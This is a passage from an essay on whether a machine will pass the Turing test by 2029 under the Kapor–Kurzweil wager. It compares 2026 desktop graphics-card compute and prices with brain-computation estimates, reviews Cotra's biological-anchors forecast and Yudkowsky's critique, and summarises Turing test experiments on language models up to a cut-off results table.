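Kapor came close to claiming that no machine could ever pass. He wrote that he could not foresee "when, or even if" a machine would succeed, and his argument from experience points towards that claim. If machines fail because they have not lived a human life, they will fail in 2129 as surely as in 2029. No number of failures could prove the claim, but one sound pass at any date would refute it. For a pass to count against Kapor, though, the judges would have to press the machine on its body, feelings and past.

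Kapor bet that no machine will pass by the end of 2029. He loses if a machine meets the wager's conditions by then, which include persuading at least two of three judges that it is human. Passing a weaker test doesn't count. In 2014, after organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, someone asked Kapor whether this had settled the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records his answer as "Not at all". If no machine meets the conditions in time, Kapor wins, but that would not prove him right about experience, since a machine might pass in 2031.

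Allen and Greaves said that AI needs software as well as hardware. That allows hardware to be necessary, in which case its growth removes one obstacle. They did not make the stronger claim that hardware growth is no evidence either way. Refuting that claim would require a record of machines built by the same method conversing better, by predictable amounts, as their computing power grew. Moravec's history of computer chess is such a record for a much narrower skill. Even a good record for conversation would not justify a date based on the brain, as critics of forecasts drawn from biology point out, because machines might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain uses to reach the same level.

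## What a desktop computer can do now and by 2030

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030, and Kurzweil once expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 by the early 2020s. In 2026, most of a desktop computer's arithmetic power is in its graphics card, a plug-in board with thousands of small processors and its own memory. Manufacturers designed these cards to draw images for games, but the cards also suit neural networks because both jobs repeat the same simple arithmetic on many numbers.

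### What $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000 buy

In November 2026, BGR's *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?* (2026) listed the RTX 5060, an entry-level NVIDIA graphics card, at about $450. Late that month, Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026) listed the faster RTX 5070 at about $840. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) listed the RTX 5080 at about $2,250 and the top model, the RTX 5090, at $6,500.

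A $1,000 computer can include an NVIDIA 5060 graphics card. A 5070 would leave only $160 for the processor, main memory, storage and everything else, so it belongs in a $2,000 computer. A $5,000 computer can include a 5080 but not a 5090, which costs more than $5,000 by itself. The speeds below are NVIDIA's published peak rates, in operations per second. The speeds given for the 5060 are upper limits, taken from the faster 5070.

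| Computer | Card | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit | Card memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | RTX 5060 | below 3.1 × 10^13 | below 6.2 × 10^13 | below 4.9 × 10^14 | 8 GB | below 672 GB/s |
| $2,000 | RTX 5070 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 6.2 × 10^13 | 4.9 × 10^14 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s |
| $5,000 | RTX 5080 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s |
| Over $6,500 | RTX 5090 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |

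A peak rate is a calculation, not a measurement. The 5070 has 6,144 small processors, and each can do one multiplication and one addition in every tick of a clock that ticks 2.512 billion times a second:

6,144 × 2 × 2.512 × 10^9 = 3.09 × 10^13 operations per second.

Real programs do less, because the processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

Someone with $5,000 could get a higher theoretical peak speed by buying several cheaper cards. Three 5070s cost about $270 more than one 5080 and have a combined peak of 9.3 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits, almost as much as a 5090. The program would have to divide its work among the cards and pass data between them, which reduces the advantage.

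### Low precision and skipped zeros

On its product page for the GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card, NVIDIA advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. At 32 bits, the card does 104.8 trillion operations per second. The advertised figure is 32 times as high because the card does 16 times as many operations at 4 bits, and NVIDIA doubles that result for sparsity.

The number of bits determines how precisely a chip can represent a number. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), from the statistics site Our World in Data, compares chips at 32 bits, which it describes as precise to about seven decimal places. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Arithmetic at 4 bits needs much smaller circuits, so a chip can do more of it at once, but those circuits only multiply and add large grids of numbers. This is most of what a neural network needs, but it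 is not much use for anything else.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If half the numbers in a grid are zeros in a suitable pattern, the chip skips them and finishes in half the time. NVIDIA's figure of 3,352 trillion operations per second for the 5090 includes the skipped operations, so the chip performs fewer than that.

Neither low-precision nor sparse figures are directly comparable with estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec counted the instructions in vision programs. Besides doing arithmetic, these programs compare numbers, move data and choose what to do next, and 4-bit circuits cannot run them. Other estimates count operations each time a signal crosses a synapse. A low-precision figure may be appropriate for these if a few bits are enough to describe a synapse's strength, but that assumption about brains needs its own evidence. Sparse figures are harder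 to defend. They include operations the machine skips, while an estimate that counts only the signals neurons send leaves out the brain's idle connections, so the comparison favors the machine.

*Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, accounts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which gives "bit-operations" per second. By this method, the 5090 does 3.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second at either 32 or 16 bits and 6.7 × 10^15 at 4 bits without sparsity. The sixteenfold advantage of 4-bit over 32-bit arithmetic shrinks to twofold, which suggests that most of it comes from doing smaller operations. The 32-bit figures are safer to compare with the brain.

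### Memory

The 5080 has about one six-thousandth of the memory that Moravec estimated for the brain, which was 10^14 bytes. Graphics cards no longer follow the old pattern of about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The 5080 has one byte for every 3,500 operations per second.

A desktop can have more memory outside the card, but it is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026) put 128 GB of main memory at up to $3,399 in October 2026. At that price, 10^14 bytes would cost about $2.7 million. Disk drives are far cheaper but far slower.

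Memory speed also limits what the 5080 can do. The card can read 960 GB per second from its own memory, or 240 billion 32-bit numbers. To reach its peak rate, it must use each number about 235 times before fetching another. A program that uses each stored number only once or twice, such as a language model writing a reply for one person, leaves the processors idle most of the time. The brain has no such bottleneck, because a synapse holds its strength where the signal crosses. Reading Moravec's 10^14 bytes once a second would take about a hundred times the 5080's memory speed.

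### The price rises of 2026

Desktop computers became much more expensive in 2026, mainly because of the price of memory chips. Manufacturers had moved production to the high-speed memory that AI data centres use, which left less for home computers and graphics cards. Gartner found that memory cost five times as much in the second quarter as a year before (Kobie, *Gartner*, 2026). The research firm Omdia found that memory and storage had risen from about 15% of a computer's price to 40% (Hale, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, 2026). If the other parts cost the same as before, that change would make a computer about 40% more expensive. The market researcher IDC forecast that the average price in the fourth quarter would be 34.8% higher than a year earlier (Windows Central, *RAM costs have "decapitated" the low-end PC market*, 2026).

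Graphics card prices rose faster. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) surveyed the cheapest available cards in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which launched at $999, sold for around $1,500 in August and $1,999 in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*.

Computing power per dollar therefore fell. At their launch prices of $549, $999 and $1,999, the 5070, 5080 and 5090 all offered between 5.2 and 5.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits. At late November 2026 prices, the 5070 offered 3.7 × 10^10 and the 5080 2.5 × 10^10. The 5090, the most powerful card, offered 1.6 × 10^10, less than a third of its launch figure.

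IDC expects computer prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027 and does not expect them to stabilise before the second half of 2028. But Jason Chen, the head of the computer maker Acer, expects prices to fall in late 2027 as Chinese factories add capacity, and he accused memory manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. At the end of November, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found that German prices for some 5090s had fallen by almost a fifth in two weeks, to €7,176. The 5070 had not become any cheaper. If IDC is right, prices will not fall for more than half the time left before 2030.

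### The measured trend

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The estimate is based on sales of 24 kinds of data-centre chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them, then fitted an exponential curve to the results.

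Over those three years, price-performance grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips. Since the data cover only one large jump, the average depends a good deal on where the series begins and ends. An older and broader study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

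Moravec and Kurzweil assumed faster growth. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade, which means the number of transistors a dollar buys doubles every year and a half. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement — how soon?* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 and that the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. That thousandfold increase requires ten doublings in nine years, or one about every eleven months, almost twice the pace Epoch AI measured for data centres.

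Desktop computers may have improved more slowly than data centres. The Foresight Institute post, written around 2009, put the cost of a trillion operations per second at about $2,500 in a complete system built around graphics processors. In a $2,000 computer with a 5070, the same speed costs about $65. Performance per dollar has therefore risen 39-fold in about seventeen years, doubling roughly every three years. This is a crude comparison of two machines, and the price rises of 2026 make the improvement look somewhat slower, but it gives no reason to expect desktops to improve faster than Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years.

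### Limits on further gains

Some of the recent improvement came from larger chips that use more electricity. The RTX 4090, the 5090's predecessor, used a newer manufacturing process than the 3090 before it. NVIDIA fitted 2.7 times as many transistors on a slightly smaller chip and got 2.3 times as many 32-bit operations for 29% more power. The 5090 uses the same process as the 4090, so any gain in efficiency had to come from better design and power management, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* points out.

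At 32 bits there was no such gain. The 5090's peak speed is 27% higher than the 4090's, but the card draws 28% more power (575 watts against 450) and the chip is 23% larger. NVIDIA also raised memory speed by 78% and added the 4-bit arithmetic, both of which help neural networks. But a home computer runs from a wall socket and releases its heat into the room, so manufacturers cannot keep increasing power this much for many generations.

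The laws of physics allow computers to be far more energy-efficient. At its peak the 5090 uses about 5.5 × 10^-12 joules for each 32-bit operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Even if an operation erases several thousand bits, the 5090 uses hundreds of thousands of times the minimum. Manufacturing, heat and the price of memory are therefore likely to limit desktop computers in the next few years well before the laws of physics do.

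Small budgets face a further limit, because a more powerful chip can cost more even when computing itself has become much cheaper. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA's GB300 chip does about 200 times as much computing as the company's P100 did in 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much. That price is within reach of a data centre but not of someone with $1,000.

### Extrapolating to 2030

If growth stays exponential, the time until a computer reaches a given level is

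years needed = doubling time × log2(required ÷ available).

With 10^14 FLOP/s available and a doubling time of 2.5 years, a computer reaches 10^15 in 8.3 years and 10^17 in about 25. A $2,000 desktop in late 2026 starts lower, at 3.1 × 10^13. This is how long it would take to match the brain for various possible values of its computing power, using the newer and older Epoch AI rates:

| Brain's requirement (FLOP/s) | Multiple of a $2,000 computer | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
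|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.3 | already reached | already reached |
| 10^14 | 3.2 | 2.9 years (2029) | 4.2 years (2031) |
| 10^15 | 32 | 8.5 years (2035) | 12.5 years (2039) |
| 10^16 | 320 | 14 years (2041) | 21 years (2047) |
| 10^17 | 3,200 | 20 years (2046) | 29 years (2056) |

Three more years of growth would make desktop computers 2.3 times as powerful at the slower rate and 3.4 times as powerful at the faster one. By the end of 2029, a $2,000 computer would do between 7 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. If prices stay high and nothing improves, it will still do about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than that. Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 is 2,000 times Moravec's mid-1980s figure of 10^13, a gap of about eleven doublings.

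Whether a desktop matches the brain's computing power in 2030 therefore depends mostly on which estimate of that power one uses. Desktops have already reached the 10^13 estimate, but on either trend they will not reach 10^15 by 2030. The growth rate affects the answer only if the true figure is close to 10^14.

The choice of precision also matters more than three years of progress. Using the 4-bit speed brings every date forward by four doublings, or seven to ten years, and including sparsity adds a fifth doubling. Someone who compares a card's advertised speed with an estimate of 10^15 could conclude that the desktop is almost fast enough, although the same card is 32 times too slow at 32 bits.

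### How the old forecasts did

In the 1980s, Moravec forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and this has comfortably come true. NVIDIA's RTX 3070, a mid-range graphics card from 2020, has a peak of 2 × 10^13 operations per second at 32-bit precision.

Moravec's later forecast of 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 is harder to grade, partly because NVIDIA counts arithmetic operations instead of instructions. US consumer prices have also roughly doubled since he made the forecast in 1998, so the fair comparison is with a $2,000 computer today. That computer has about a third of the required speed. It would reach the full speed in 2029 at the faster growth rate and in 2031 at the slower one, so Moravec would be right to within a couple of years. Of the three dates he offered in 2000 (2019, 2029 and 2039), 2029 looks best. He also expected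 memory to keep pace with speed, but it is short by a factor of thousands.

This was partly luck. A 5070's speed is about 300,000 times Moravec's figure for the personal computers of 1999, which does work out to a doubling every eighteen months. But his figure was for a general-purpose processor. Part of the gain came from switching to graphics cards, which do far more arithmetic but are harder to use for other kinds of work.

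Kurzweil's original hardware dates were much too early. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about twenty years. After allowing for inflation, a desktop in 2026 falls short by a factor of about 650 at 32 bits and 40 at 4 bits. Closing the 32-bit gap would take another 16 to 23 years. He also predicted that an average computer would equal 1,000 brains in 2029. That is out of reach even with the lower estimate he had adopted by 2024, 10^14 calculations per second per brain, because 1,000 brains would then require 10^17. With the lower estimate, his more modest claim that a cheap computer would match one brain still holds, but for around 2030 instead of 2020.

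## Whether computing power is what decides

Whether desktop computers reach 10^15 FLOP/s in 2035 or 2039 matters to the Turing test only if, to pass, a machine needs about as much computing power as a brain. One way to check is to count the operations in a machine that has already passed short tests. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a convenient case because it passed such tests in Jones and Bergen's experiments when given a persona prompt, and Meta published its size and training compute.

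### Running the model

To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers describe the model as dense, meaning that it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Each token therefore takes

405 × 10^9 × 2 = 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP.

*LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of how fast chips can run language models, counts Llama 3's operations in the same way but also includes the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones. These comparisons add little to the total in a short conversation.

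At five tokens a second, the model needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Five tokens is almost four words, which is fast for a typed test. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts conversational speech at about 2.5 words a second and good typing at slightly more than one.

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 FLOP/s, is about 250 times what the model uses. If the model wrote nonstop for a five-minute test, it would perform about as many operations as a brain running at that rate performs in 1.2 seconds. Even Moravec's mid-1980s estimate, 10^13 operations per second, is more than twice what the model uses.

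The comparison is a little unfair to the brain, which also handles sight, hearing and movement during a conversation. Still, Turing seems to have been right that speed would not be the difficulty. But at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.6 × 10^12 binary digits of storage, about 1,600 times his figure of 10^9.

### What stops a desktop from running it

A $2,000 desktop has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost eight times what the model needs to produce five tokens a second. But it can't run the model that fast, because its graphics card has 12 GB of memory and the parameters take up about 200 GB even at 4 bits each. Meta's researchers trained the model at higher precision, and rounding the parameters to 4 bits may make it converse somewhat worse.

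The computer must also read all 200 GB again for every token. At five tokens a second, that means reading about 1,000 GB a second, slightly more than the memory of an RTX 5080 can deliver. A data centre reads each parameter once for a whole batch of conversations, but someone running the model at home must do all that reading for a single conversation.

Seventeen RTX 5070 cards would have just enough memory to hold the model, and would cost about $14,300 at late November 2026 prices. Ordinary main memory is cheaper, at up to about $6,800 for 256 GB in October, but much slower. A desktop's main memory runs at roughly 100 GB a second, at which speed the model would produce one token every two seconds, or 22 words a minute. Many people type no faster than that, so a patient judge might not notice. A desktop could therefore hold this conversation with a few thousand dollars' worth of memory,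 and more computing power would not help.

Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces both the arithmetic and the number of parameters read from memory, though the computer still has to store the whole model.

### Training

Meta's researchers used far more computing power to build the model than anyone needs to run it. They report a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A standard rule, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models, gives the same answer: training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

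6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. Training the model took about 40 times as many. The training would have taken 1,200 years on a single computer as powerful as that brain, and about 39,000 years on a $2,000 desktop running at its peak speed.

So 10^15 FLOP/s was far more than the model needed to hold a conversation, but training it at that speed would have taken unreasonably long. Meta did the training once, in a data centre, and anyone with enough computer memory can now run the model. Moravec had foreseen this arrangement for robots, but neither he nor Kurzweil based his predicted date for a pass on the computing needed for training.

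The ratio of 40 depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^13 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^22 operations in thirty years, and the model used 4,000 times as many. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the model used less than half as many operations as the brain. People certainly learn from much less text than the model did. Someone reading four words a second without sleeping would need more than 90,000 years to read 15.6 trillion tokens.

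None of this settles how much computing a machine needs for the two-hour test in the wager. Two hours at five tokens a second comes to 36,000 tokens, well within the 128,000 the model can take in at a time. But the model might still contradict itself or fail to handle a determined judge, and a stronger model might need much more computing for each reply. Many recent models write long hidden chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B wrote 250 hidden tokens for every visible one, it would need about 10^15 FLOP/s to produce five visible tokens a second.

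### Cotra's forecast from training compute

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a brain-based forecast that focused on training. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale, which is much harder to achieve than passing a Turing test. Epoch AI summarises her approach as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

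Her central estimate of the brain's computing power was 10^15 FLOP/s. She raised this to 10^16 for a transformative model because the neural networks of 2020 seemed crude compared with the brain. She then estimated how many parameters the model would have. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she thought a model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep pace with a person. Her central figure was about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain and about 700 times the number of parameters in LLaMa-3.1-405B.

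Larger networks need more training data, so the training compute rises faster than the size of the model. Her formula was

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second, and P is its number of parameters. K and α come from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need. H is what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether an adjustment improved it. They can tell almost at once if the task is predicting the next word, but it might take years if the task is running a company. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training compute was about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons and about 10^38 for long ones.

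She also considered three other starting points: the operations a brain performs while growing up, the amount of information in the human genome, and all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. After weighting these possibilities, she estimated when somebody could afford the training, given trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

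LLaMa-3.1-405B was trained with about 260,000 times less computation than the lowest of her median estimates for a brain-sized network. This is consistent with her view, because she expected much smaller models to be good at conversation, such as a language model that handles customer service calls. She thought that learning to write grammatical English that makes vague sense in context has a horizon closer to a single token than to several minutes.

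If a machine could learn to stay consistent through a two-hour test only by practising whole conversations, with a verdict at the end of each, H would be 7,200 seconds and the formula would multiply the training compute by thousands. But handling each reply well might be enough to handle two hours well. Cotra guessed that the horizon for customer service would be much shorter than the average call.

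### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, attacked the report in an essay. He argued that nobody could predict when AI will arrive from even a careful estimate of the brain's computing power. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Forecasters have a graph of only the first, and in his view biology doesn't supply one for the other two.

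Yudkowsky's best-known illustration compares computing power to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they use computing just as differently. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He concluded that good enough programmers could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses.

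He also tested the report's assumption that the computing needed for a given task halves every two or three years as methods improve. If that had been true in the past, researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because those methods could barely train networks with many layers. This seems a strong point against assuming that new ideas reduce the computing needed at a steady rate. But the rate could still be steady over the next few years, when researchers may be refining a method they already have.

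*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, argues that Yudkowsky misunderstood the purpose of Cotra's report. Karnofsky thought Cotra had described one very expensive way to build transformative AI that might work, rather than the way researchers would build it. By the time somebody can afford that method, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so he treated her estimate as something like a soft upper limit on the date. He had made the same argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had found in the method.

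Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more electricity, and if machines had begun to see and recognise speech just as their consumption approached the brain's. He thought computing power did have this sort of record. This answers the analogy well because it gives a reason to prefer computing power to electricity as a measure. But the record he had in mind was rather loose, and an upper limit on the computing power needed holds only if the method that uses that much would work.

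Yudkowsky suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving performance at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against his view, although developers also added new training methods. Karnofsky thought something "not too far off" the GPT design was a strong contender, and so far that looks like the better guess.

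### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He judged that Cotra had been right about most of the things people criticised at the time. AI had improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, as she expected, and her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But he no longer found her median date in the 2050s plausible.

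He attributed the error mostly to Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The later estimate he used was 200%, a tripling. Combined with the growth in hardware and spending, this meant that "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 that she and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

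Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no machine has done. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become an easy task.

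When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander noted that this matches current expectations. That is a weak test of the model, since human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, but the shift does show how sensitive the date is to assumptions other than the brain's computing power. Alexander found that the choice among Cotra's brain-based starting points made little difference because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. He was unsure whether this was good design or luck.

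Alexander gave Yudkowsky a mixed verdict too. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and he seems to have been right. But he had also expected new kinds of AI to make her calculation obsolete, and Alexander didn't think that had happened. Alexander thought the closest candidate, the arrival around 2024 of models that do more computing while they answer, was too small a change to count. That judgment is debatable, because a forecast based on training compute leaves out gains from running a model for longer, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that forecasters would be measuring the wrong quantity.

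### Computing power as a necessary condition

The evidence that language models need a great deal of training compute is strong. Meta's researchers trained three Llama 3 models of different sizes by much the same method:

| Model | Training FLOP | FLOP per token | Memory at 4 bits | MMLU score | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 4 GB | 69% | 33% |
| 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 35 GB | 84% | 47% |
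| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 203 GB | 87% | 51% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on either. The scores rise with training compute, which is evidence that sceptics about hardware could fairly ask for, though the tests measure exam performance and not conversation. The smaller models' scores also don't reflect their training compute alone, because Meta's researchers used the largest model to improve the smaller ones.

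Better methods also depend partly on computing power. A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances in AI methods and found that researchers needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate the biggest ones. This supports Moravec's complaint that thirty years of slow machines had held the field back.

But the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate, all about three- or fourfold a year. If this compute fell threefold every year from mid-2024, training a model to match LLaMa-3.1-405B would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP by the end of 2029. A desktop doing 10^14 FLOP/s would still need almost thirty years to train such a model, but a modest data centre could do it quickly.

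Computing power is also not enough. In a comment on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that suitable training data may be a larger obstacle, and that developers of language models were lucky because people had already written so much text. This is particularly true of conversation. Without that text, a data centre in 2024 would have been of little use for passing a Turing test.

### Computing power as a rough guide to dates

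A weaker claim is that forecasters can use the brain's computing power to predict roughly when human-like machines will arrive, even if nothing special happens when a computer reaches it. The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP gives this some support. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3 was trained with 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the lifetime figure, and Google's PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24, about two and a half times the figure. Developers therefore passed the lifetime figure between 2020 and 2022, shortly before language models began to do well in Turing tests.

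The match is less impressive given the uncertainty in the brain estimates. If the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the lifetime figure is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the training compute of all three Llama 3 models, GPT-3 and PaLM. A forecaster using this range could have claimed success if machines had passed the test in any of a good many years.

Karnofsky defended even the old forecasts on these grounds. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. If it arrives in the next few decades, Karnofsky thinks that was an impressive prediction to make so far ahead, when most people thought nothing of the kind was near. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to take AI seriously, but too loose for a bet with a deadline. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he points out that a more cautious version of Cotra's calculation, with chip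 performance per dollar doubling only every 3.5 years and eventually reaching a ceiling, still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The more cautious assumptions moved the median by almost half a century, while a difference of months could decide the Kapor–Kurzweil wager.

### Computing power as irrelevant

Yudkowsky counted available computing power as one of the things that determine the date. He denied only that the brain's computing power can be used to estimate how much a machine will need. He did not claim that computing power doesn't matter, which, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the Llama 3 scores or with the money that companies spend on data centres.

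The calculation for LLaMa-3.1-405B mostly supports him. Someone who expected a pass when a computer reached 10^15 FLOP/s would have overestimated the computing needed for conversation by a factor of 250, and left out a training run that would have taken that computer 1,200 years. These errors shift the predicted date in opposite directions, so a forecast that contained both could still be about right.

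LLaMa-3.1-405B also passed short tests, although no $1,000 computer could run it at a normal speed. The table suggests that the 8B model would fit on a cheap graphics card, so if a model of that size learns to converse well enough to pass, a $1,000 computer from 2026 will be able to run it.

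## What the Turing tests run so far have found

Before language models, no program did well in a Turing test that researchers took seriously. In several controlled experiments, judges have now picked a language model as the human at least as often as they picked the real person. The models had instructions on how to seem human, most conversations were short, and few judges had any special skill.

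### Before language models

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It looked for patterns in what a person typed and answered with stock phrases, often by turning a statement into a question. Weizenbaum did not write it to pass a Turing test, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that he objected when people treated it as a candidate. Researchers still use ELIZA as a weak opponent to check that their judges can recognize a machine.

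From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize gave a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars to the best chatbot entered. Temtsin and colleagues also list a $25,000 prize for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test, and a $100,000 prize for passing a version that also required a robot body. The organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, but no program won either of the larger prizes.

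When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was announced to have passed the Turing test in 2014, critics objected to its character as well as to the use of Turing's 30% forecast. The developers had presented Goostman as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and judges may have excused gaps and mistakes in a foreign child that they would have noticed in an adult.

### Two-party tests of language models

In 2023 about 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a language model. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. They therefore mistook machines for people 40% of the time, but they must have recognised real people more than 68% of the time, so the machines were still much less convincing than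 people. Some players amused themselves by pretending to be chatbots.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a public online test with a similar result, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Their best version of GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games, against 22% for ELIZA and 20% for the older model GPT-3.5. Judges called real people human 66% of the time, well above GPT-4's rate.

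In later two-party experiments by the same group, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and its successor GPT-4o in 77%. The group prompted the models to act young and sassy, know little and be bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this persona to Goostman's, since both characters gave judges an excuse for weak answers.

### Older models in three-party tests

Three-party tests of GPT-4 went much worse for the machine. In one, Restrepo Echavarría had judges play ten seven-minute games against ChatGPT-4, and they correctly identified it in nine. He put its probability of passing at 0.98%, but that figure is the chance that judges who were guessing would get exactly nine of ten games right (10 ÷ 1,024). It is evidence that the judges were not guessing, rather than a probability of passing. Temtsin and colleagues also criticize the study for using very few games and leaving out basic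 details, such as whether judges spoke to both witnesses at once.

Temtsin's group ran a more careful test of GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit, and each participant played only once. Of 37 judges, 36 identified the machine. The judges typically took more than five minutes, and the group suggests that machines may have passed other tests because judges had less time.

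### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the largest three-party experiments, published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human, how confident they were and why. The machines paused before replying, longer for longer messages, so that their speed would not give them away.

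The participants completed 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen could use. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a judge had time for only about four questions to each witness. These were the machines' win rates:

| Machine and prompt | Students | Paid online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
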